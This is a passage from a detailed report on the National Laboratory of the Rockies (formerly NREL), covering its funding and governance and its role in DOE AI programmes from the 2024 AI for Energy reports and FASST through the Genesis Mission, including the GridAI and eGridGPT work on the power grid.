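# NREL's role in US Department of Energy AI initiatives, from "AI for Energy" to the Genesis Mission

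## The laboratory and how it takes part in federal AI policy

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is an energy research centre in Golden, Colorado. It is one of the 17 national laboratories of the US Department of Energy (DOE), most of which are owned by the government and run by contractors. Until December 2025 it was called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and worked mostly on solar cells, wind turbines, biofuels, efficient buildings and the electric grid.

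Since late 2023 the lab has also taken part in DOE's programmes on artificial intelligence (AI). Its role is easy to overstate, because DOE, other laboratories and the White House were involved in nearly everything it worked on. Knowing who runs, funds and directs the lab helps clarify that role.

### Origins, operator and name

The lab grew out of the oil crisis of 1973. In 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that set up the Solar Energy Research Institute to look for alternatives to Middle Eastern oil, and in 1977 the government chose Golden as its site, according to Inside Climate News' *'Renewable' No More*. The institute went through layoffs and funding cuts under President Reagan. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush made it a national laboratory and renamed it NREL. NREL's *Laboratory History* dates the change to 16 September.

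DOE owns the site, but the researchers work for Alliance for Energy Innovation, a company formed by two research organisations, MRIGlobal and Battelle Memorial Institute. The terms are in the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Description/Specification/Statement of Work* (2026), the part of the contract that defines the lab's work. DOE first awarded the contract in 2008 and has extended it twice without competition, most recently to 30 September 2028. A third extension is not guaranteed. In *This Is a Request for Information (RFI) Only* (2026), DOE asked other organisations whether they would bid to run the lab.

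The lab's main sponsor inside DOE used to be the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE). On 20 November 2025 DOE published a new organisation chart, which Groom's (2025) Reuters article *Trump energy department reorganizes around fossil, nuclear priorities* described as favouring oil and nuclear power over renewables and efficiency. EERE became the Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation (CMEI). CMEI also absorbed several smaller offices, including those for manufacturing supply chains and for state and community energy programmes, according to U.S. Department of Energy (2025) slides and a staff email in E&E News' *Wright overhauls DOE, reflecting shift in US energy priorities*.

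DOE renamed NREL the National Lab of the Rockies eleven days later, on 1 December 2025. In the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Renames NREL "National Lab of the Rockies"* (2025), Audrey Robertson, the assistant secretary in charge of the office that sponsors the lab, said, "We are no longer picking and choosing energy sources." When Inside Climate News asked for details, DOE replied that the name reflected a focus on "energy addition" rather than on particular resources. Bill Ritter, a Democrat and former governor of Colorado, told the same outlet that people could reasonably worry about the lab's standing in renewables research.

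The lab's contract matters more than its name. DOE rewrote the lab's mission in the contract on 6 March 2026, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Prime Contract Modification Index* (2026). The new text directs the contractor to make the lab a national leader in fields including critical minerals, AI, data centers and grid integration. It does not contain the word "renewable", and it uses "solar" only in the name of a building.

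### Budget and staff

The administration tried to cut the lab's money far more deeply than Congress allowed. In May 2025 it asked for $99.8 million for the lab in fiscal year 2026 (which began in October 2025), against $444.7 million in fiscal 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2025). The lab ended up with $510.1 million. That was 6 percent less than the $543.6 million of fiscal 2025, by the count in the U.S. Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). (The earlier tables had put fiscal 2025 at only $350.5 million.)

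The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would in effect keep the laboratory open but end much of its research. The administration asked for $245.7 million, of which $187 million would go to facilities and infrastructure. Funding for solar ($55.2 million) and wind ($30.6 million) would be eliminated, and funding for buildings would fall from $45.6 million to $4 million.

No line in these tables is labeled AI, so the lab's spending on it cannot be determined from them. Funding for the lab from DOE's electricity office, which pays for work on the grid, fell from $32.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $10.7 million in fiscal 2026, even as power for data centers was becoming a federal priority. Most of the drop came from the transmission planning and permitting line, which went from $15 million to $1 million.

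According to a National Laboratory of the Rockies web page, the lab's total turnover was $1.1 billion in fiscal 2025. This is about twice its DOE allocation. DOE's tables leave out balances from earlier years, and the lab also earns money from state and tribal governments and from companies, as its spokesperson said in *Trump, Congressional Republicans propose big cuts for Western renewable energy labs, research* (Baumhardt, 2025).

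The size of the sponsoring office's own cut is less clear. CPR News' *National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130* (2026) gives a 10 percent cut, to about $3.1 billion for fiscal 2026. A U.S. Department of Energy budget table shows a 39 percent cut, from $3.10 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.88 billion in fiscal 2026. The lab's own budget line is a better guide to how the lab fared.

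According to The Colorado Sun (2026), the lab lost 114 staff and contract positions in May 2025 and another 134 employees on 9 February 2026. A lab spokesperson attributed the February losses to "existing and projected funding levels and alignment with DOE priorities". Physics Today (2026) also linked them to the cut in the sponsoring office's budget.

Estimates of the remaining workforce differ. An NREL overview gives 3,568 full-time equivalent employees in September 2024. In March 2026, the lab's contract gave a figure of about 3,000, while DOE's notice to potential bidders gave about 2,600. The lab's website listed "nearly 4,000" in May 2026, but that number includes postdocs and interns. The two rounds of layoffs cut roughly 250 jobs, less than half of even the smallest drop between the 2024 and March 2026 figures. Resignations, unfilled posts and different ways of counting presumably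 account for the rest.

### Who sets the task and who decides

Much of the work in this history began with an executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. DOE turns the order into tasks and assigns them to one or more laboratories. Because the order does not appropriate money, DOE pays for the tasks from funds Congress has already approved. The laboratories supply staff, data, computing time and analysis. DOE then decides what to publish, fund or adopt, or sends the result to the White House.

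Under the lab's contract, DOE defines the outcomes it wants and the contractor chooses the methods. DOE then scores the results, and the score helps to determine the contractor's fee. The lab also has a standing duty to advise DOE on the "scope, structure, and direction" of energy programmes and policies. To do this, it has access to much more sensitive government and company information than an ordinary contractor does. In return, the contractor must put the public's interest above its own and keep the lab's policy analysis objective and independent.

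This arrangement creates an obvious tension, because DOE is the customer for the lab's policy analysis and also grades the contractor, sets its fee and may soon put its contract out to bid. That is a reason to check a study's assumptions, and who chose them, before relying on its conclusions, though it does not show that anyone distorted a particular study. The division of labour can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. A DOE spokesperson told Baumhardt in August 2025 that the laboratories, not the government, make personnel decisions, but CPR News attributed the layoffs that May to DOE.

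The lab's researchers have done three different jobs in DOE's AI programmes. One was to help write research agendas, which set out the energy problems AI might help with and what solving them would take. These agendas are not binding, and the people who write them have no say over whether DOE or Congress funds their recommendations.

The laboratory also took part by helping to build shared AI systems. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Genesis Mission*, the lab is an "infrastructure partner" in the American Science Cloud (AmSC). The AmSC is the computing and data environment for the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to join its laboratories' computers, data and instruments in one AI platform. It is possible to tell whether such a system works, but with so many laboratories involved, it can be hard to tell whose work was responsible for the result.

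The lab has also analysed how to supply data centers with electricity, for DOE and for local planners. NREL's overview mentions projects in Utah and in Loudoun County, Virginia. This work counts as AI policy only because the electricity powers AI, and a study of whether a region has enough power plants may not involve machine learning.

NLR is one of the smaller partners in DOE's AI initiatives. Its DOE funding for fiscal 2026 is $510 million, compared with $910 million for Argonne National Laboratory and $2.2 billion for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which both have far larger supercomputers. NLR's qualification for taking part is its work in applied energy. It formed a collaboration with DOE's other two applied energy laboratories, Idaho National Laboratory and the National Energy Technology Laboratory, to apply AI to grid planning and permitting, the autonomous operation of energy systems,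 faster delivery of new power plants, and materials design.

### What the lab had to offer

In November 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, NREL published a fact sheet, *National Renewable Energy Laboratory Supports the U.S. Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. It is promotional, but it gives a fair inventory of what the lab could offer DOE.

The newest addition was Kestrel, a supercomputer that arrived in 2023 and, according to NREL, increased the lab's computing power more than fivefold. Some of Kestrel's nodes have only ordinary processors, which suit many physics simulations. Others also have graphics processors, which researchers use to train most neural networks. More than 60 computational scientists worked at the lab.

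Other laboratories had bigger computers but could less easily match NREL's test equipment, most of which is in or around the Energy Systems Integration Facility (ESIF), a building in Golden that is also open to outside researchers and companies. ESIF specializes in an experiment called power hardware-in-the-loop. A computer simulates a grid in real time and calculates the voltage at the point where a device, such as a battery inverter, would connect. An amplifier applies that voltage to a real inverter. Sensors measure the current that the inverter draws or delivers and feed the measurement back into the simulation, which uses it to calculate the next step. The inverter therefore behaves as though it were on the grid, and engineers can test its response to a blackout without interrupting a real power supply. According to the lab's contract, ESIF is the only place in the country where researchers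 can do this at megawatt scale with a full system of many devices.

Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems (ARIES) extends the same idea across the lab's sites, including the Flatirons Campus to the north, where DOE proposed in April 2025 to put a private data center, according to The Colorado Sun. ARIES can handle systems from a few kilowatts to 20 megawatts, and from a single device to thousands, with real and simulated devices working together. This is useful for AI because grid-control software needs training, and no utility would let an untrained controller run a grid that serves customers. The fact sheet describes ARIES's combination of simulations, experimental records and live equipment data as a "realistic—but safe" environment for training these controllers.

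The remaining asset was data. NREL put its research output at hundreds of petabytes, from more than 20 scientific fields, and said it had designed many of its core datasets with foundation models in mind. These are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Most studies on the fact sheet's reading list are narrower. Several use surrogate models, which learn to approximate slow physics simulations and run in a fraction of the time. One helped researchers lay out wind farms across the country for wake steering, which means turning a turbine slightly so that its wake misses the turbines behind it. Two papers used surrogates for the physics inside lithium-ion batteries. A program called PolyID predicted the properties of millions of possible polymers and narrowed them to a short list. So by late 2024 the lab had long experience building specialised models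 for energy, but much less to show in the large general-purpose models that DOE's later programmes envisaged.

The fact sheet listed five principles for developing safe AI, which were human agency and oversight; scientific and technical robustness; suitability and sustainability; transparency and explainability; and fairness, equity and justice. It also described red-teaming, in which researchers attack an AI model to find its flaws before an adversary does. The Cyber Range, an isolated part of ARIES, let them do this without endangering real equipment. This is clearly an appropriate test for AI that might one day run part of a power grid. But the fact sheet doesn't identify any model that the lab attacked or give any results, so it is evidence that the lab could run such tests, but not that any model is safe.

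A year later, NREL's description of ARIES had changed more than the equipment had. NREL's November 2025 overview, published days or weeks before the renaming, presents ARIES as a testbed for an "all-of-the-above" energy strategy and a way to help the country lead in powering AI. It refers to "energy abundance" instead of the 2024 fact sheet's "clean energy mission", and no longer includes the principles for AI development.

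### Timeline

- October 2023: President Biden signs executive order 14110 on AI, which gives DOE several tasks.
- April 2024: DOE and its laboratories publish reports on the uses of AI in energy.
- July 2024: DOE proposes Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a national AI programme built on its laboratories.
- April 2025: President Trump signs executive order 14262 on the reliability of the electric grid.
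- September 2025: DOE begins Speed to Power, an initiative to hasten large generation and transmission projects.
- November 2025: President Trump launches the Genesis Mission by executive order.
- July 2026: DOE announces the first Genesis Mission research awards; the National Laboratory of the Rockies has a part in 12 and leads four of them.

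## The 2024 "AI for Energy" reports and the FASST proposal

Two reports on AI and energy with similar titles came out in April 2024. The Department of Energy's *AI for Energy* (2024), subtitled *Opportunities for a Modern Grid and Clean Energy Economy*, responded to an order from President Biden. Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy* set out a longer-term research agenda from a workshop of the national laboratories. NREL researchers contributed to both reports but did not lead either.

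The workshop report's contributors assumed that a large new programme, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), would pay for their agenda. FASST needed $2.4 billion a year, and the bill that would have provided the money never passed.

### DOE's own report

In section 5.2(g) of executive order 14110, President Biden directed DOE to publish a report on how AI could improve planning, permitting, investment and operations for the electric grid. He also directed DOE to work with outside partners on foundation models for clean energy, grid reliability and other uses, according to *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a 2024 slide presentation by Rick Stevens, who led computing research at Argonne National Laboratory. Stevens used most of his slides to argue for FASST.

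DOE's report, published on 29 April 2024, lists three NREL researchers, Choi, Jain and Emami, among its contributors. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named 15 of its own researchers who had worked on it (PNNL, 2024). NREL also contributed less visibly, through energy analysis. DOE took its description of the country's 2035 power plants from an NREL study, so the lab's modelling, though not AI work, helped define the grid that AI was supposed to help run.

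### The Argonne workshop and NREL's part in it

NREL had already taken part in DOE's AI planning. It is listed first among the four laboratories behind the department's *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report* (2022), and it was one of eight behind the 2023 report *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, which was organized by AI technique, according to Stevens's slides. The next workshop was organized around energy problems instead. About 100 experts met at Argonne National Laboratory on 14 and 15 December 2023 and split into groups on nuclear power, the grid, carbon management, energy storage and energy materials. They then spent three months on the report, according to Argonne's press release *How artificial intelligence can transform U.S. energy infrastructure*.

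The credits list Ray Grout and Benjamin Kroposki of NREL among 22 "key contributors" from 11 laboratories. Kroposki co-led the power-grid group on both days with Court Corley of PNNL, and the agenda set aside the second afternoon for the group leaders to write. Two more NREL researchers, Peter Graf and Ryan King, attended. All three members of the program committee were from Argonne.

Some catalogue records also name William Tumas of NREL as an author, but the report doesn't list him as a contributor or participant, so the attribution is doubtful. The press release names NREL as one of four labs that "produced" the report and lists Oak Ridge among the "additional" contributors, although Oak Ridge had more key contributors than NREL.

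The chapters are unsigned, so no particular passage can be credited to NREL. The references in the grid chapter suggest that it had several authors, perhaps including Kroposki. The chapter cites his article on the growing number of devices connected to the grid, and an NREL report on how small energy resources can steady the grid's frequency. The passages on the weaknesses of AI cite papers by Mihai Anitescu of Argonne.

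### What the grid needs from AI

One of the grid chapter's three grand challenges is to run the grid proactively. Operators increasingly have to manage rooftop solar panels, car chargers, batteries and smart appliances as well as large power plants, and by the chapter's estimate they will have to compute perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as many control signals. An AI system would combine readings from many kinds of sensors, predict supply, demand and equipment failures over periods from less than a second to several days, and recommend adjustments before problems occurred.

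Another challenge was to protect the grid from storms, breakdowns and cyberattacks, using AI to diagnose disturbances and propose responses in real time. The remaining challenge was to plan an entirely clean electricity system by 2035, a goal of the Biden administration. Surrogate models would let planners test many more scenarios, and language models would help with permits. About 3,000 authorities have a say over large wind and solar projects, and about 28,000 over installations such as batteries and car chargers. Some of these authorities have not fully digitised their rules.

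The contributors acknowledged that AI did not yet meet the grid's requirements. The most basic problem was keeping within hard limits, such as the maximum current a power line can carry and the range in which voltages must stay. Because electricity spreads over every available path, a change at one power plant alters the flow on many lines. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better schedules and penalizes it for breaking limits, but this tends to produce a model that breaks limits rarely, and the grid needs one that never does. A schedule that costs slightly more than the best possible one is acceptable, but one that overloads a line can cause an outage. The chapter mentions a promising remedy, which is to replace the model's proposed schedule with a nearby one that satisfies every limit.

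Stability is also hard to guarantee. An AI controller changes the state of the grid, and that state becomes the controller's next input, so a small error can grow with each cycle into a dangerous swing in voltage or frequency. For many conventional controllers, engineers can prove that such swings will die out. Neural networks that approximate the grid's behaviour usually lack such a proof because they do not follow the same equations. The contributors wanted networks whose structure would rule out instability.

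Rare events pose a different problem because training data contain few examples of them. If a serious fault occurs in one hour out of 10,000, a model that always predicts "no fault" will be right 99.99 percent of the time but useless to an operator.

The chapter contrasts this with weather forecasting, where an AI model called FourCastNet had already matched conventional forecasts using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Most weather data are public, but grid data are held by hundreds of companies and agencies, and security rules restrict some of them. The chapter therefore proposes AI that could learn from many companies' records without exposing any one company's data.

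The chapter estimated that foundation models for the grid would require about 500 specialists: 100 in AI and data science, 100 power engineers and analysts, 200 software engineers and system integrators, and 100 in cybersecurity. The work would also need tens of thousands of graphics processors and the capacity to handle at least 100 petabytes of data, but the chapter did not estimate the cost of the staff or computing. NREL had about 60 computational scientists, so it could have supplied only a small part of the team.

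As an example of the state of the art, the chapter describes a project that used 4,096 nodes of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. The project used conventional optimisation to work out how to run a grid with 10,000 junctions under 32 forecasts of renewable output and 1,000 possible failures. Yet the chapter concludes that the careful use of AI is "the only option" for managing such a complex system through the energy transition. The rest of the chapter does not support this conclusion. The weaknesses it describes are a good reason to fund research, but they do not rule out meeting much of the need with better conventional software and easier data sharing.

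### Why a less accurate model can be better

Argonne National Laboratory's workshop report includes a short example of the kind of AI that would suit critical energy systems. It compares two models, which can be called the erratic model and the steady model. The erratic model is 99 percent accurate for 80 percent of the time and 50 percent accurate for the rest. The steady model is 80 percent accurate for 99 percent of the time. On average, the erratic model is clearly better:

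0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 50% = 89.2%

The example does not give the steady model's accuracy for the remaining 1 percent of the time, but its average must lie between 79.2 percent, if it is always wrong in that time, and 80.2 percent, if it is always right. The report prefers the steady model even though its average accuracy is at least nine percentage points lower than the erratic model's.

This is because grid operators have to prepare for a model's bad periods. Suppose an operator keeps enough spare generation to cope when one prediction in five is wrong, but not when half are. The steady model's errors would exceed that margin at most 1 percent of the time, or fewer than four days a year. The erratic model's errors would exceed it 20 percent of the time, or 73 days a year, and near-perfect predictions on the other 292 days would not make up for the resulting blackouts. The bad days might also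 coincide with heatwaves and winter storms, when conditions differ most from the training data and mistakes do the most harm.

This reasoning assumes that nobody can tell when the erratic model is performing badly. If it gave a reliable warning, operators could use it 80 percent of the time and another method for the rest, and it might well be the better choice. Elsewhere, the report similarly recommends AI controllers that revert to safe behaviour or call for a person in unfamiliar conditions.

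Neither model would be fit to run a grid by itself, because the same passage states that autonomous operations have "no tolerance for failure", and even the steady model is wrong a fifth of the time. The example is a useful guide to what developers should optimise, but not a safety standard.

### The claimed savings

The workshop report's executive summary claims that AI could shorten schedules for new clean energy designs by about 20 percent and save hundreds of billions of dollars by 2050, but it gives no source or calculation for either estimate. Argonne National Laboratory's press release repeats the savings claim, also without a source.

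According to the summary, design and licensing can take up to half of the time needed to bring a power plant to market. The wording leaves unclear whether the 20 percent reduction applies to the whole schedule or only to those stages. If it applies to the whole schedule, and AI speeds up only design and licensing, AI would have to shorten those stages by at least 40 percent. If it applies only to design and licensing, the whole schedule would shrink by at most 10 percent.

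The savings are at least possible. According to the summary, the country is expected to invest trillions of dollars in energy infrastructure by 2050, and a 10 percent saving on $3 trillion would be $300 billion. But this calculation only shows how large the saving would have to be, and is not evidence that AI would achieve it.

The nuclear chapter has better evidence that time and money could be saved. NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing its application for a small reactor. The formal review took six years, after eight years of preliminary contact with the regulator. A language model could plausibly speed up some of the paperwork, but NuScale's case does not show by how much. The 20 percent and the hundreds of billions are best treated as hopes until someone tests this on real applications.

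### FASST and the DOE AI Act

Stevens gave an overview of FASST on the first morning of the workshop, seven months before DOE published the details. The nuclear chapter also refers to AI technology "developed through the FASST initiative". DOE unveiled the plan on 16 July 2024 and pledged to build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) reported that the plan depended on funding from Congress.

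FASST had four parts: data, computing, models and applications. The laboratories would clean and combine their scientific data. DOE would acquire machines to train and run AI. Researchers would use these machines to build foundation models, which other teams would adapt to particular tasks.

Stevens's targets included a training collection of 1,000 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers break text and other data, within five years. Llama 3, a leading open model at the time, had used about 15 trillion. Energy systems would supply 63 trillion of the total. Stevens also wanted 2,000 full-time staff and, by fiscal 2030, 12 AI hubs, 12 foundation models and 60 applications. He warned that the effort would stall if the laboratories did not prepare the data on time.

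The money would have come through a bill that Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced on 10 July 2024. The bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all, according to *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It would also have required the federal energy regulator to write rules on using advanced technology to shorten the queues of power projects waiting to connect to the grid, according to Axios' *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024).

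As introduced in Congress in 2024, the *Department of Energy AI Act* would have required at least eight AI research centers, each at a national laboratory with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. It would also have required DOE to write a strategic plan consistent with the "AI for Energy" workshop report. That requirement would have given a non-binding agenda unusual influence. It was also somewhat circular, because the report already assumed the program that the bill would create.

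Two of the 11 foundation models that Stevens proposed, one for clean energy systems and one for smart grids and infrastructure, closely matched NREL's work. The lab also had the data and test equipment advertised in its November 2024 fact sheet, and it was developing eGridGPT, an AI assistant for grid control rooms. A center with the minimum $30 million a year would have added about 7 percent to the lab's fiscal 2024 funding from DOE. But the laboratories would have had to compete for the centers, and Stevens's slides do not assign a hub to NREL.

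### The arguments over cost and control

DOE argued that FASST was needed because companies would not do this work by themselves. Stevens argued that commercial AI would not meet DOE's needs in science and national security. DOE already had the most capable scientific computers, a very large scientific workforce and, by his account, more scientific data than anyone else in the world. He also thought the government would need experts independent of the companies it regulated. In *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, 2024), the bill's sponsors also emphasised the value of using existing laboratories and staff.

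The cost is harder to defend. Stevens himself advised teams to start building applications immediately with open models and swap in better ones later. This was sensible advice, but it means DOE could have gained some of FASST's benefits without training its own models, which would have needed a great deal of new computing power. The workshop report's materials chapter calls the energy demand of training ever-larger models unsustainable and recommends exploring smaller ones. The report's key findings also warn that AI methods change so fast that quite different ones may soon overtake those in use, which is awkward for a programme that would buy hardware and train models on a five-year plan.

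The plan also had a governance problem, because laboratory staff wrote the research agenda and their laboratories would have competed for the money and run the centers. Stevens sat on the workshop's program committee, presented FASST to the participants and then promoted it in public. Congress therefore needed independent advice on whether the plan was worth $12 billion, although Stevens's role was not improper, since few outsiders know DOE's computers and data as well as he does.

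Stevens described DOE as a possible "trusted neutral party" on AI regulation, but a department would find it difficult to stay neutral about AI while trying to lead the world in building it. The bill provided for research on safety and reliability, and for a programme to evaluate AI risks in consultation with the departments of defense, homeland security and commerce and the intelligence agencies. However, DOE would have run that programme as well as developing the models. Corley, who led the grid group with Kroposki, told PNNL that AI had to be trustworthy and safe before large-scale deployment, and that verifying this would take more research.

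The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The energy committee replaced its entire text and sent it to the Senate calendar on 21 November 2024, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so FASST lost its means of getting the $2.4 billion a year. The Genesis Mission revived FASST's central idea in November 2025.

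## The lab's work in the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, a week before DOE renamed the lab. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform would give researchers access to supercomputers, scientific datasets, foundation models for particular sciences, and AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. It would also connect to robotic laboratories so that AI could direct experiments and learn from the results. The order assigns no task to any individual laboratory, so NLR's role depended on DOE.

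The Mission kept FASST's central idea of combining the laboratories' data and computers to train scientific foundation models, and emphasised AI agents and automated experiments. It dropped the request to Congress for $2.4 billion a year and the accompanying bill's programme for evaluating AI risks. The order's safeguards instead cover cybersecurity, classified information and the vetting of users.

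### Deadlines and early funding

Trump set DOE these deadlines:

| Date in 2026 | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January | List at least 20 national challenges that AI could help solve |
| 22 February | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
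| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November | Report to the president on progress |

DOE exceeded the required number of challenges. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the total at 26. In February, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the Mission, said teams were on track for the coming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The inventories and the progress report are harder to check because the order does not require DOE to publish them.

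DOE probably met the loosely worded August deadline. On 22 July it promised winners of its first research awards access to the platform, including AI models, agent software and supercomputers, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). But the platform was far from finished. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*, an undated website, describes what the system will do "once deployed" and refers to science teams using "early prototypes".

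The order provided no new money, so DOE relied partly on a July 2025 law that gave it $150 million for scientific AI, mainly to prepare data, and gave its nuclear security agency another $115 million, according to Zhang (2025) in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. In December DOE announced more than $320 million in awards, funded by that law and other appropriations, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). Of this, $40 million went to the American Science Cloud (AmSC) and $30 million to the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), an Argonne-led group that develops shared models and tools.

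Some of this predated the order. DOE first invited applications for some of the awards in 2024, and the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood dates AmSC's funding to four months before the order. The Mission then adopted AmSC as the base of its platform.

### How the platform joins the laboratories

The 17 laboratories already share a fast network, but researchers who use several sites need many different logins and interfaces. The American Science Cloud (AmSC) adds a common layer on top, as Inder Monga, one of its deputy leaders, explained in Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). The computers and data stay where they are. American Science Cloud (2026) slides describe an environment, without central servers, for tools that the laboratories contribute.

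By May 2026, researchers could sign in once to search a central register of DOE data, send files between sites, and submit jobs remotely to three large computing centres, at Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge. They could also query commercial or open AI models through a single gateway. Only people at DOE laboratories had access at that stage, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), a talk for particle physicists.

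Scientific instruments can join the same chain. *Demo Descriptions*, from a 2026 conference held by ESnet, DOE's science network, includes an example from SLAC, a laboratory in California. An X-ray laser there sends data to a supercomputer at Berkeley, where a neural network finds the bright peaks in the X-ray patterns. The results return to SLAC.

NLR is one of the "infrastructure partners", which connect their own computers, data or software to AmSC. The conference programme lists ten partner projects. A slide by Deborah Bard, AmSC's product manager, shows that staff from Oak Ridge and Berkeley make up AmSC's leadership office.

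Monte Lunacek and Kristi Potter co-lead NLR's part. Their main contribution is HERO, a framework that gives the lab's researchers access to AmSC services as they become available. They also want HERO to supply other laboratories with agents that can run long jobs, such as simulations that may take hours or days. An agent can submit a simulation, leave it running and return when the output is ready. Researchers would not have to learn each computer's commands, but an agent that misunderstands a request could waste days of computing time.

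The programme lists the project as "VEE-ARIES/HERO", which suggests a link with the lab's ARIES test platform, but the description covers only HERO. Connecting ARIES would arguably be the more distinctive contribution, because several other partners are also building agents and few laboratories have comparable grid equipment.

NLR is also working to make different kinds of data usable together. A power grid is a network of connected points, a weather record is a series of values over time, and a simulation may produce thousands of quantities at once. Language models don't easily handle any of these. Patrick Emami, who also contributed to DOE's 2024 report, is on a team building foundation models that can handle all of them, according to *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains* (Medeiros Coad, 2026).

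### The grid team and the problem of multiple failures

Dozens of NLR researchers joined model teams, each of which brought together several laboratories to build AI for one national problem. Benjamin Kroposki, who had co-led the grid group at the 2023 workshop, led NLR's part of the grid team, GridAI. The team set out to build a shared AI platform for common grid studies, including contingency analysis.

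Contingency analysis tests what would happen if part of the grid failed. The software removes one component, such as a transmission line, from a model of the grid, recalculates the flow on every other line, and flags overloaded lines and voltages outside their safe range. Then it restores the component and removes the next. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which serves 15 states and Manitoba, evaluates about 10,000 contingencies every few minutes, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*.

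A storm can knock out several components at once, and the number of combinations rises very quickly. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures, but the number of possible pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

and there are about 167 billion possible sets of three. Suppose one computer needs a hundredth of a second per case. It would finish the single failures in 100 seconds, the pairs in almost six days and the sets of three in about 53 years.

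Engineers cannot simply infer the effects of two simultaneous failures from the effects of each failure alone. A grid may withstand the loss of either of two parallel lines if the other can take over its load, yet losing both may cause a blackout. Planners do not need to study every combination, since a storm mostly threatens equipment in its path, and they can divide the work among many computers. They still have to leave out a great many cases.

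A surrogate model needs less computation for each case because it predicts flows and voltages directly instead of solving the grid's equations each time. Medeiros Coad reports no speed or accuracy figures for GridAI, but IBM Research and its partners have published some for a similar surrogate, GENCO. Brookhaven Lab does not name NLR among the partners.

GENCO calculates power flows up to 30 times faster than a standard solver. At that speed, all the pairs in the example above would take under five hours, but the sets of three would still take about 21 months. The developers also tested it with up to 20 components out of service. Its typical error, measured by how far the predicted flows departed from the conservation of power, was about a third that of the simplified equations the industry uses for fast calculations. The developers then validated it on the layout of Hydro-Québec's 1,200-junction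 network with a year of operating data.

The GENCO surrogate does not yet work reliably on a grid whose layout is entirely new to it. Its developers recommend it for screening cases, not as a replacement for existing tools in live operations. GENCO would evaluate most scenarios, automatic checks would flag predictions that break physical laws or indicate a dangerous state, and a conventional solver would recalculate the flagged cases. This arrangement is sensible, but if GENCO predicts a plausible, safe state for a case that is really dangerous, the checks may not flag it, and the conventional solver would then not recalculate it.

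The size of the gap depends on the error rate. Microsoft's *GridFM* reports that another grid surrogate, GridSFM, sorts workable from unworkable grid states with 95.3 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of case. If 100 of 10,000 contingencies were dangerous, a model with that success rate on both kinds would miss about five dangerous ones and raise about 465 false alarms. The false alarms are tolerable because a solver can recheck them quickly, but the misses could matter a great deal and are most likely in unusual conditions.

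GridAI worked on federated learning to get around the limits on sharing grid data. In this method, each utility trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The National Laboratory of the Rockies lists this work among the team's activities but gives no results.

### eGridGPT in the control room

GridAI also drew on eGridGPT, the lab's earlier control-room assistant, which uses a large language model. When something goes wrong, operators may have only minutes to respond. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists their tasks as reading the alarms, working out what else could fail, recalling similar cases, simulating possible responses and issuing instructions.

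eGridGPT would help with several of these steps. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, such as how to relieve an overloaded line. The system interprets live data from the grid and simulates the effects of possible actions. It then recommends what to do, and the operator makes the final decision, according to Global Transmission's *NERC's eGridGPT model*. (The headline wrongly credits the system to NERC, the body that sets reliability standards.) The lab's plans pair the language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid.

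The simulation is important because a language model can give a fluent answer that is physically impossible. A digital twin can reject such an answer only if the twin matches the current state of the real grid. The twin also cannot show that the language model considered the best option. Human approval is a limited safeguard because an operator under pressure may accept a recommendation without much scrutiny.

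There is little public evidence of how well eGridGPT works. The abstract of *eGridGPT* (2024) calls it an "innovative concept" intended to prompt discussion. A later NREL white paper, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, lists data quality, model validation and certification among the obstacles to using such systems. A useful test would give operators the same simulated emergencies with and without the assistant and compare their speed and mistakes. The lab's published descriptions do not report such a trial.

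Money for this work has also come from outside the Mission. DOE's solar office funded the research that Seong Choi presented in *Control Room of the Future*, including an eGridGPT dashboard for alarms. The administration wants to end that office's support for the lab.

### Materials and minerals

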